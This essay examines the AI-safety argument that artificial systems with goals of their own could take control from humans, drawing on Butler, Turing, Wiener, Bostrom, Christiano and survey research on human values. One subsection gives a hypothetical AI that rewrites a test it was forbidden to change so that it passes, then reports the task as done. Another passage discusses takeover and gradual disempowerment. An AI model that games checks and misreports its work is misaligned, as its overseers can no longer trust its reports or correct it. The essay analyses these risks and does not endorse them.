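# Artificial Systems with Goals of Their Own and the Loss of Human Control over the World

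## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. One of its main concerns is that artificial systems could come to have goals of their own, and that humans could then lose control over the world. An artificial system, as the term is used here, is a made thing that chooses actions. Today that mostly means an AI system whose core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that engineers tune on data. The concern itself is older than the computer. It rests on an argument that several authors supplied in pieces over a century and a half, and that has five steps when someone puts the pieces together:

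1. So far, human goals are the only ones that steer the world.
2. Humans share a biology, and this limits how far their values diverge.
3. Artificial systems do not share that biology, so they lack the limit.
4. Capable artificial systems whose goals diverge from human goals could take the steering from humans.
5. People should therefore create such systems with caution.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims of fact. Step 1, which comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), describes the world up to now, and a counterexample would refute it. Step 2 makes two claims, that human values lie close together and that biology keeps them there. A critic could accept the first but credit the closeness to trade, law or upbringing instead. The usual picture behind step 2 comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom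 imagines a space of all possible minds where humans form one small cluster. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet an observer with their two brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. Bostrom adds in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how a brain works, so the picture is only an illustration.

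Step 3 combines a fact with a prediction. Nobody disputes the fact that a computer program has no ancestors that competed for food and mates. Bostrom infers that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically" about food, injury, offspring or reputation, whereas even an alien, if it had evolved, probably would care about some of them. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises Bostrom's view as there being "no special reason" to expect shared goals. But this does not show that the goals will differ, and something other than biology might keep an artificial system's goals close to human ones.

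Step 4 is a conditional prediction about systems that are capable enough and whose goals diverge enough. Some authors make much stronger predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for strict limits on AI, thinks AI that surpasses humans in every capacity is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build such AI with anything like present methods. The five-step argument requires only that a very large and permanent loss could happen, because even a modest chance of one would make caution reasonable.

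Step 5 is a judgement about what people ought to do, so facts alone cannot establish it. It also needs a premise that the short version leaves out, that losing control would be bad enough for humans to outweigh what they would gain from the systems.

### Where the steps come from

The last part of the argument is the oldest. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler asked what creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it themselves by giving machines more and more power to regulate their own working. This is step 4, and Butler also proposed the most extreme form of step 5, destroying every machine. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave reasons for step 4. In *Intelligent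 Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after machine thinking began, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He concluded that people should expect them "to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to step 3 and gave a more moderate version of step 5. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described people and machines as agencies "essentially foreign to each other" and warned against assuming that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers. The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism to step 4. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better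 one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

None of the four set out steps 1 and 2, and they disagreed widely about step 5. Butler and Good both made the prediction in step 4 but drew opposite practical conclusions from it. Butler expected humans to live rather comfortably as the machines' domestic animals and held that the interests of the two were inseparable, yet he still called for war against the machines. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this, because the same letter imagines steam engines courting. Good, as Gizmodo points out, opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, though he attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good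 (1959) left open whether the result would be utopia or extermination, and held that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

### The terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. A woman who takes an umbrella because she expects rain is an agent. So is a chess program that scores the position each move would lead to and plays the move with the best score. A vending machine is not an agent. Bostrom cites people's complaints that a slow one is "thinking" as an example of how readily humans attribute minds to simple devices. The definition does not require consciousness or feelings.

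A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Filing a tax return, an example from Bostrom, is instrumental for nearly everyone, because people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. For a man who plays the piano alone for pleasure, playing is a final goal. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Humans usually value their own survival for itself, while a machine might not, yet still have a reason to keep running because it cannot finish its work once someone has switched it off. Bostrom calls this overlap in means between agents with different ends *instrumental convergence*.

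*Values* are the lasting preferences by which an agent ranks outcomes. For example, a mother who turns down better-paid work abroad year after year to stay near her children values being close to them. Her wish for an ice cream on a hot afternoon is also a preference, but it isn't a value because it passes within hours.

*Value divergence* is the extent to which two agents, given the power to choose, would choose different outcomes. If a brother and sister inherit a house that he would sell and she would keep, their values diverge on that point, though neither would want the house destroyed. The definition mentions power because agents who lack it may act alike even when their values differ. Two junior employees with opposite plans for their firm may do identical work for years, and their colleagues learn of the difference only when one of them becomes the director. Similarly, a system that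 can do little may behave as its owners wish, whatever it would choose if it could do more.

*Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend or value. A satnav that picks the shortest route and sends a lorry down a farm track is slightly misaligned with the driver. In an example from Wiener, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory did what the owner had asked for, but maximum output was not what he really wanted. Wiener wrote that people using such machines had better be sure the purpose they put in is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

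An *independent goal* is a final goal of an artificial system that no human gave it and no human would endorse. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner would have an independent goal if it came to seek out the sunny patch by the window and stay there, whether or not the floor was clean and with no gain to its battery, when nobody had built in that goal or wanted it. The factory's goal of maximum output was foolish, but it is not independent, because a human set it. A goal that arose by accident is not independent either if people are glad to keep it once they learn of it.

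### How engineers make a present AI system

Engineers make the kind of system behind today's chatbots in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they show the network an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, and the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the network's numerical values to make the actual next words or pieces a little more probable. By the end, the network can continue almost any text, including text about what people want and why.

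Engineers then turn this predictor into something that follows instructions and carries out tasks, partly with worked examples and partly with *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score from a person, another model that imitates human judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Training then adjusts the network to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

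In 1951 Turing proposed a rough version of this, in which a schoolmaster would teach a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He expected that the machine would later treat other conditions as desirable because they had so often gone together with pleasure. The teacher chooses when to press the keys but not everything the machine comes to associate with them, so the machine could acquire goals the teacher did not choose. Similarly, engineers today pick the texts, the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write a final goal into the network, and they have to test it afterwards to find out what it tends to pursue.

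The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, an early critic, thought it impossible in principle for machines to have goals of their own. He wrote in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there, that a machine has no will. He argued that any "intentions" it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). If Samuel was right, the argument can still warn about badly chosen instructions, but not about machines with goals of their own.

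Wiener's best evidence that machines can be original was a draughts program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. This does not fully answer Samuel, because although the strategy was new, the goal of winning was still the programmer's. Present training methods challenge Samuel's position more strongly, since programmers no longer write the rules that lead from instructions to behaviour. Systems trained this way could therefore have goals of their own, though whether any do is a question for experiment.

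### An unwanted means to a human goal

Suppose a company tells an AI system to fix a program until it passes a set of tests, and forbids it to change the tests. The system cannot find the bug, so it rewrites one of the tests so that it always passes, and reports that the work is done.

The system has broken a rule, and its owners would object. But they gave it the goal of passing, and it tampered with the test as a means to that goal, so the tampering was an unwanted instrumental goal. An independent goal would have to outlast the task. If the system went on altering tests in projects where nobody had asked it to pass anything, and where doing so didn't help with any work people had given it, then altering tests would begin to look like a goal it pursued for its own sake.

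Investigators might therefore tell the two apart by varying the situation. They can give the system a fault that it is able to repair honestly, or withdraw the demand that the tests pass, and see whether the tampering stops. A single incident will seldom settle the matter, because either kind of goal can lead the system to rewrite the test in the same way. Reinforcement learning often rewards a passed check, so a system might come, by Turing's route of association, to pursue the high score itself against the wishes of everyone who set the task, which would be an independent goal.

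An unwanted means can also do as much damage as an independent goal. Wiener imagined a learning machine that controls weapons after training on a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may score a win that the country does not survive, even though humans supplied every goal. The distinction matters more for the remedy than for the damage. Better rules would correct Wiener's machine, but a system with an independent goal would carry that goal into the next task, however carefully people had worded that task.

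## Why humans alone have set goals for the world so far

Christiano arrived at step 1, the claim that only human goals steer the world, by asking what will determine how the world looks in fifty years. Most of the forces he lists can have enormous effects but aren't directed at any outcome. An asteroid might hit the earth, the tectonic plates will shift, and landfills will hold more bottles because people keep throwing bottles away. Human desire is the exception. People who want a building to keep standing will mend the roof after a storm and prop up a wall that starts to lean, so they work towards the same result whatever accident happens.

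How much human goals shape the world depends on what people are able to do. A country with dams and pumps can decide where a flooding river goes, which villagers with spades mostly cannot. Christiano observes that as human capacities have grown, goal-directed actions have tended to gain influence relative to everything else, and he expects this to continue. Together these points amount to a *human monopoly on goal-setting*, the claim that human preferences are the only goals with a large and lasting influence on what the world becomes. Christiano's summary states the claim strongly, calling humans trying to influence the future the only goal-oriented process that shapes society's course. His fuller discussion says only that there are "very few" such forces apart from human preferences, and he warns that this part of his essay rests on speculative abstractions.

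He finds the monopoly a great cause for optimism, because if humans survive for the long run and nothing else is pursuing goals, the world should end up looking roughly as they want it to. He uses "want" broadly, to include a preference for a rich and diverse future and a concern for other forms of life, in contrast to a self-replicator whose only goal is to fill the universe with copies of itself. A year earlier, in *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argued that how good a world is depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good. Both arguments assume that people who have no rivals will get what they want, which is a separate and more doubtful claim than that they have no rivals.

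### Language, accumulated knowledge and cooperation

Before the ancestors of humans had language and culture, their effect on their surroundings was much like that of other large primates, according to *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024). The paper attributes the later growth of that effect to a feedback loop. Groups with better shared techniques got more out of their environment, so they grew and spread, and larger groups then developed more techniques. Collective scavenging and hunting began somewhat more than two million years ago, probably alongside an early form of language, and each made the other easier. Herding, irrigation and industry came much later. The world's largest city had about 1,000 inhabitants at the start of the agricultural revolution and about a million at the start of the industrial revolution, and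 it has about 25 million now.

Language lets people learn from other people's experiences, and over many generations this produces knowledge that no individual could have worked out. Bitter manioc, for example, is a root crop that contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who skipped some of the work would notice nothing wrong at dinner. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that the practice therefore lasts only if people follow it even when their own reasoning tells them they could skip steps.

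Humans also cooperate on a large scale with people who are not their relatives. Ants and termites divide their labour too, but they usually live among close kin. Among humans, the division of labour has made people with different skills permanently dependent on one another, which is the central point of *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*. Farmers and surgeons, for instance, rely on each other for food and medical treatment. Such cooperation also allows a goal to outlast the people who first had it. For example, many builders of medieval cathedrals worked on towers they knew they would never see finished.

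Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, tried to estimate how much culture contributed to the spread of humans. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, he compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species and compared the area each lineage covers with its age, number of species and spread of body sizes. He used this comparison to estimate roughly how much evolutionary change accompanies a range of a given size. By that estimate, a typical mammal lineage would have needed 88 million years to occupy the land that humans reached in under 300,000, and would have split into about 2,200 species along the way. The calculation shows that something other than genes was mainly responsible for the human expansion, but it cannot identify the cause. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution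 and took no part in the research, thinks culture was probably a key factor but says the decisive one could also have been cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture of them.

### Measuring human dominance

Weight is one common measure of dominance. Humans make up 36% of the total mass of mammals, their livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals only 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that as recently as the 1850s, wild mammals weighed roughly 200 million tonnes, about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half.

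The figure for wild mammals is the least certain, because researchers had population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Our World in Data nevertheless judges that no reasonable correction would bring wild mammals' share close to 10%.

However, weight is only indirect evidence about goals. Cattle account for 38% of mammal mass, slightly more than humans do, but they don't set goals for the world. There are so many of them because people want beef and milk. The measurement is relevant to Christiano's claim because more than half of the world's mammal mass consists of animals that humans keep, mostly for human purposes.

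### Other animals

Wild animals have goals. A wolf that circles a herd to cut off a calf chooses its actions for their expected results, so it is an agent, and no human gave it the goal. It is also independent of people, except that it has to live on the land they leave it.

Animals can also have a large physical effect. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, multiplied the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. Every day, a large share of the sea's zooplankton and of the fish in its dim middle depths swims about a kilometre up or down to feed and escape predators. Over a year, this adds up to roughly as much movement as all human walking and cycling, but these animals are not trying to bring about a particular kind of ocean. Humans have cut the total movement of animals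 in the sea by more than half since 1850 through whaling and industrial fishing, but they did so in pursuit of food and oil and did not aim at that result either. On land, human movement measured this way is about 40 times that of all wild mammals, birds and arthropods combined, even though wild land animals outweigh humans about tenfold.

Animals have goals too, but they lack the reach to impose them on the world, because they cannot build on the techniques of earlier generations to anything like the human extent. The reason for this is still unsettled. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* credits Denton and colleagues with the proposal that several separate barriers hinder the accumulation of culture, so few species would ever get past all of them.

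### Firms and states

Firms and states are more serious rivals to humans in setting goals for the world, because they have goals and can affect much of it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) classes such organised groups with AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals and make a difference to society. In his view, corporations, courts and states can be agents in their own right, over and above their members. If List is right, the claim that only humans have set goals for the world was, strictly speaking, false long before computers existed.

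The goals of such a body can also differ from those of the people in it. Suppose every director of a cigarette company privately wishes people smoked less. Each still votes for the plan that sells more cigarettes, because they owe a duty to the shareholders and any director who ignored it would soon be replaced. The company then pursues higher sales, even though none of its directors wants them for their own sake.

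In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) describes governments, corporations and charities as semi-autonomous constructions that people designed to serve the common good. He argues that because the designers were imperfect, the organisations "developed goals of their own", which over time never exactly match what the designers intended. He says no intelligent chief executive believes that their company efficiently maximises the benefit of its shareholders. Hillis thinks organisations still serve people, though imperfectly, and that humanity could not even feed itself without them. He expects thinking machines to be similar, "only more so".

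Christiano's example of PepsiCo suggests why organisations have served human goals well enough so far, though imperfectly. He imagines an organisation that pursues goals no human shares, and that campaigns for new laws, develops technology and shapes other organisations to suit those goals. He writes that it would be surprising, though not unthinkable, for PepsiCo to control 30% of the world's resources and devote them to a mission no human cared about. The law helps prevent this at present by requiring the people who run the company to act in its owners' interest, and so does the fact that the company consists of people. The second restraint is harder to get round, because managers can evade a law but the company cannot operate if all its staff stay at home.

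PepsiCo's profit is also an instrumental goal for the humans involved, since the shareholders want it for what it buys. If the firm ran itself, profit could become a final goal. Such a company might still be useful to society because it would have to sell things people want, but its own goal would be worthless to them. Christiano considers whether society could make a firm seek profit only when this is in humans' interest, and finds the idea too complicated for a confident prediction. He also doubts that people could keep managing such an economy themselves, since a minority of seven billion humans might have to supervise the equivalent of seven trillion office workers. He thinks that regulation could prevent this outcome at a lower cost than it could prevent rapid growth, but that most people don't much care whether those who hold resources share their long-term values, and won't do much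 about it.

A state has more power over its members than a firm does, because it can compel them. It may fight for years in a war that most of its citizens want to end. But it needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to fund both. The police who force the unwilling to comply are also people. A government falls if enough of these people stop obeying it. If machines took over these jobs one by one, governments would depend on people less and less, which is one route to what later authors call gradual disempowerment.

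### Markets, natural selection and cultural evolution

A market can push the world in a definite direction without having a goal. Prices combine the goals of buyers and sellers, giving more weight to people with more money. The result comes about only because people trade, though it may be something none of them wanted, such as a landfill full of bottles. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* makes a bolder claim. It compares grain farming in humans with fungus farming in ants and termites, and argues that farming gave rise to a new whole that fundamentally changed the position of the individual. Even if that is right, a whole does not necessarily have a goal. One would have to show that it corrects its course towards some outcome, and a market that moves from one product to another as tastes change does not seem to be aiming at a particular outcome.

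Natural selection has no goal either. A virus that spreads more easily becomes more common because it leaves more copies. Selection did shape human desires, so it is better to count it as one of the causes of human goals than as something that competes with them. Its influence on people may also be weakening. Waring and Wood argue in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* that better health and survival now come reliably from hospitals, sanitation and schools rather than from genetic change.

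That leaves cultural evolution, the process by which some practices spread and others die out. It depends closely on people. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* gives the example of arrowheads, whose shape changes over the generations because makers copy whoever is successful or admired and introduce small variations, some on purpose and some by accident. Each maker has a goal, but none of them needs to intend the shape that eventually results.

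This hardly matters with arrowheads, but the same process can change whole societies in ways their members would have refused. The main example in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is the rise of farming. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies were larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if they'd had a choice. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

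Competition between societies is not an agent and does not prefer some outcomes to others, so humans still had a monopoly on setting goals for the world. But the spread of farming weakens the case for Christiano's optimism. Humans were the only beings with far-reaching goals at the time, and the world still moved in a direction few of them would have chosen. Waring and colleagues think a similar process produced today's environmental crises, as groups that exploited nature more intensively outgrew the others.

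People today evidently have some freedom to ignore competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, and some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit. Assadi suspects that this freedom may be temporary. Most societies now live far above subsistence, which may not last, and technology has been changing too fast for competition to weed out less efficient ways of living. A world government, very strong agreements between states or weapons that greatly favour the defender could each keep competition in check, but it is hard to be confident that any of them will come about.

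### What remains of the claim

So far, the only things with goals that have had a large and lasting influence on the world are people and the organisations that cannot act without them. This holds even if firms and states are agents, whereas Christiano's stronger wording, that people are the only goal-oriented process, would then be false. The weaker claim is enough for step 1, but organisations could stop depending on people, and the claim does not imply that people get the world they want.

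People have also never held this position equally. The hunter-gatherers who lost their land to farmers lived in a world steered by human goals, but not by their own. Hillis judges that democracies today serve corporations more effectively than they serve individuals. Travel is a rough indicator of who can act on their wishes. High-income countries have 16% of the world's people and about 30% of all human movement by the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, while low-income countries have 9% of the people and about 4% of the movement. A labourer with no say in how the world is run might therefore ask what he would lose if artificial systems took over from the humans who run it now. That depends partly on how much his values overlap with those of powerful strangers simply because they are all human.

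## How far shared biology keeps human values together

Step 2 of the argument claims that shared biology limits how far human values diverge. If it does, the labourer has a good deal in common with the powerful strangers who run his world. Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect people to share the same kinds of motives, and surveys show how similarly people rank them. Neither the theory nor the surveys establish what people would do if nothing held them back.

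### Why sexual reproduction makes people alike

An *adaptation* is a feature that spread through a species because it helped its bearers or their relatives to reproduce. Complex adaptations such as the eye need many genes working together. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so if the genes for building an eye varied a lot from person to person, hardly any child would get a complete set. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, conclude that the genes behind a complex adaptation must be much the same in everyone. They helped to found evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind as adaptations to problems that human ancestors faced.

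In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes. If each gene is carried independently by one person in ten, only one person in a million has all six. The genes almost never benefit their carriers, so selection hardly favours them. Even if half the population carried each gene, only one person in 64 would have all six. If 99% carried each gene, 94% would have all six.

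Complex adaptations must evolve gene by gene. A gene that is useful by itself becomes nearly universal, and a second gene that depends on it brings a reliable advantage only after that. Once several others depend on the first gene, most changes to it do harm, so it tends to stay as it is. For example, some genes that control the growth of human embryos have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. Because the genes behind a complex adaptation depend on one another, two rival designs for a human mind could not easily persist side by side. Their carriers would have children together, and the children would inherit a jumble of both.

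People can still differ in degree. Tooby and Cosmides compare the body to a car engine, which stops if one part is radically altered but keeps running with a hose of another colour or a part that works slightly better. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share the same basic design. Tooby and Cosmides expect minds to vary in the same way. For example, if all humans have a mechanism that regulates aggression, some may inherit a lower threshold for setting it off, or a "shorter fuse".

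Evidence that genes contribute to differences in personality does not refute a universal human nature. Heritability measures how much of the *difference* between people comes from genetic differences. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, even though genes specify it.

Humans vary a great deal genetically, which is puzzling if a working design has to be uniform. Tooby and Cosmides think the main reason is disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins of the bodies they live in, so unusual proteins are an advantage. They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The people inside would notice little difference, but termites from the wooden house could not eat the other two. By the estimates they cite, 85% of human genetic variation lies within a local group, 8% between tribes or nations of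 the same "race" and 7% between "races". A Swiss villager therefore differs genetically from his neighbour far more than the average Swiss differs from the average Peruvian.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory allows for exceptions. Men and women differ in sets of coordinated features, and so do children and adults. Different strategies can also persist when each does better the rarer it is. For instance, a few aggressive individuals may prosper in a peaceful population, but when aggression becomes common, aggressive individuals mostly injure one another. Yudkowsky treats the sexes as the only exception. Tooby and Cosmides are more cautious and accept that one gene could switch between two strategies, provided that everyone carries the instructions for both.

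A reader who commented on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population carries another gene that it depends on. The first gene's advantage is then five times weaker, but it can still spread as long as it does no harm on its own. The rule is therefore a strong tendency rather than a law.

*Genes and Cultures* (Ehrlich and Feldman, 2003) raises a more basic objection. It rejects the idea that natural selection programmed most human behaviour into the genome, and it calls evolutionary psychology a series of "just-so" stories that rests partly on the mistaken belief that early humans all lived in one environment. This is a serious problem for explanations that trace, say, a taste for revenge to life on the savannah. It weakens the argument from sexual reproduction less, because that argument does not depend on what the ancestral environment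 was like. But the argument from sexual reproduction covers only complex adaptations, and it does not show that any particular value is one.

Even a universal mechanism can produce very different results. Tooby and Cosmides note that diet decides whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, though no diet will turn her into a dog. They mean that the environment can only bring out what the genes allow. But workers and queens look different and live differently, and under this theory human cultures could develop equally different values from the same inherited mind.

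*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) describes human values as a combination of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The mammalian values include attachment, anger, play and the distress of loss. If this account is right, biology guarantees that all humans share the motives they have in common with dogs, but it guarantees much less agreement about property, punishment or the rights of strangers.

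### How similarly people rank their values

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a survey in which people rated 56 values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to the value) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers grouped the values into ten types and compared the averages for representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, including 2,339 people from across France and 207 adults in Osaka.

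Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to, ranked first in the value ratings that Schwartz and Bardi compared across nations. Self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came next, and power came last. The mean correlation between each nation's ratings and the average of the others was 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The lowest was 0.80, in Chile. The mean was similar among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations (0.90) and about 19,000 students in 54 (0.91).

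The African samples fitted less well, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Answers from some of these samples were also less reliable, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The main result is less worldwide than it looks, because the only African sample among the 13 representative ones consisted of white employees in Midrand, a town in South Africa.

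The agreement could have causes other than biology. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people resist values that clash with human nature, but also that parents and leaders discourage values that would disrupt the group. A village whose members all put power first, for example, would have trouble bringing in the harvest. They call this explanation plausible but say there is no definitive evidence for it. They also tested whether neighbouring nations had copied each other. Outside Africa, nations resembled the rest of their region only about 0.01 more closely than the world average, so copying between neighbours probably explains little of the agreement. Modern schooling could still have made teachers and students more alike everywhere.

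In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The judgement was favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed dominance.

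Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended this work in *Moral universals* by using a computer to count morally relevant words in accounts of another 196 societies. They again found most of the seven values in most societies. In both studies, however, the researchers looked for cooperation, and a society that praises bravery and loyalty may praise them most in men who raid its neighbors.

### How much the answers of different groups overlap

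A correlation between national averages gives little information about the spread of individual answers. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, therefore estimated how much of one group's range of answers another group shares. Suppose the answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers typically scatter around their average.) The overlap is the area that lies under both curves when they are drawn on the same axis.

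The curves cross halfway between the two averages, at a distance of *d*/2 from each. To the right of the crossing point, the shared area is the upper tail of the lower-scoring group. To the left, it is the lower tail of the higher-scoring group, which has the same size. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, each tail has the area Φ(−|d|/2), and so

overlap = 2Φ(−|d|/2).

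| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 2 | 32% |

Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large, yet the two groups still share more than two thirds of their range.

Hanel and colleagues applied the measure to World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They compared groups on 22 variables, including the ten value types that Schwartz and Bardi used, trust in other people and several moral attitudes. The overlap averaged 97% between women and men, and 96% between income groups, age groups and levels of education. Countries differed more, with an average overlap of 84%. A separate analysis of about 54,000 people in 29 European countries gave similar results.

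Some countries differ far more than the average. On personal and sexual morality, which included abortion and homosexuality, the lowest overlap between two countries was 6%, or a gap of nearly 3.8 standard deviations by the formula. Pakistan was the least permissive country, and the Netherlands and Sweden were the most permissive. On violence within the family, Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%, although the average answer in Rwanda was also on the unjustifiable side of the scale. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons, all between countries, had both an overlap of less than half and typical answers more than half the scale apart.

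Two groups can overlap heavily on each value but much less on their whole combination of values. If they differ by half a standard deviation on a single value, they overlap by about 80%. If they differ by that much on each of ten uncorrelated values, the combined gap is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6 standard deviations, and their complete profiles overlap by only about 43%. Real values are correlated, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

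Small differences in averages also matter more at the extremes. With a gap of half a standard deviation between two groups' averages, people who score more than three standard deviations above the lower average are four to five times as common in the higher group. This hardly matters when millions of people vote, but it could matter a great deal if a single fanatic got a powerful weapon.

Two groups' values can overlap heavily even when people within each group disagree bitterly. If half the citizens in each of two countries regard abortion as murder and the other half regard it as a right, the overlap between the countries is 100%, although each country is evenly divided. The measure shows that one can infer little about a stranger's values from their nationality, sex or income, not that those values are close to one's own.

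For the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues (2018) set up a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Across the world, visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China, and stronger in one that included much of Latin America. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they don't represent their countries. The results suggest that people can agree on which reasons matter but disagree about how much weight to give them.

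### What a questionnaire cannot ask

All of these surveys measure values that humans are already known to hold. Schwartz and Bardi drew their list from earlier research, existing surveys and the texts of the major religions. None of the surveys included a goal such as covering the land with identical metal cubes. They can therefore show that people give similar weights to known human values, but not how much of the range of possible goals those values cover.

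Schwartz and Bardi invited researchers in 18 countries to add as many as six values that mattered in their own culture and were missing from the survey. The additions fit the existing ten types, which suggests that cultures differ mainly in how they weigh a common set of concerns. This is arguably better evidence for step 2 than the correlation of 0.92. However, the people who proposed the additions were all academics, and they might have overlooked something that a herder or a monk would have mentioned.

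People can also agree about values and still want conflicting outcomes. Immanuel Kant tells a joke about King Francis I of France, who says that he and his brother Charles V want the same thing, Milan. The two kings would have given the same answer on a questionnaire, but value divergence, as defined at the start, depends on which outcomes people would choose if they had the power, and each king would have chosen to rule Milan himself. Benevolence causes a milder form of the same problem, since two mothers who both put their own children first may want the same place at a good school.

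### Cruelty and moral change

In 1994, extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. Many of the killers were neighbours of their victims, spoke the same language and went to the same churches. Shared biology and a largely shared culture did not prevent this. The killers acted from fear, obedience, greed and loyalty to their own side, which are all familiar human motives, so the killings are not evidence that they had alien values. Ordinary motives can lead people to choose outcomes that their victims desperately want to avoid.

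Psychopathy is harder to reconcile with the claim that biology keeps human values together. People with this condition feel little remorse or sympathy, but they can reason, plan, want status and enjoy company. The theory of Tooby and Cosmides allows for this, because a mechanism that everyone inherits can vary in strength, and Yudkowsky adds that a single mutation can disable one altogether. Biology therefore makes a complete lack of sympathy uncommon but not impossible. Even a difference in the strength of an inherited mechanism may make someone a dangerous colleague rather than a helpful one.

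Whole societies can also change their moral values. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1750 and illegal in nearly all of it two centuries later. Human genes changed very little in that time, so the same biology must be compatible with both accepting slavery and condemning it.

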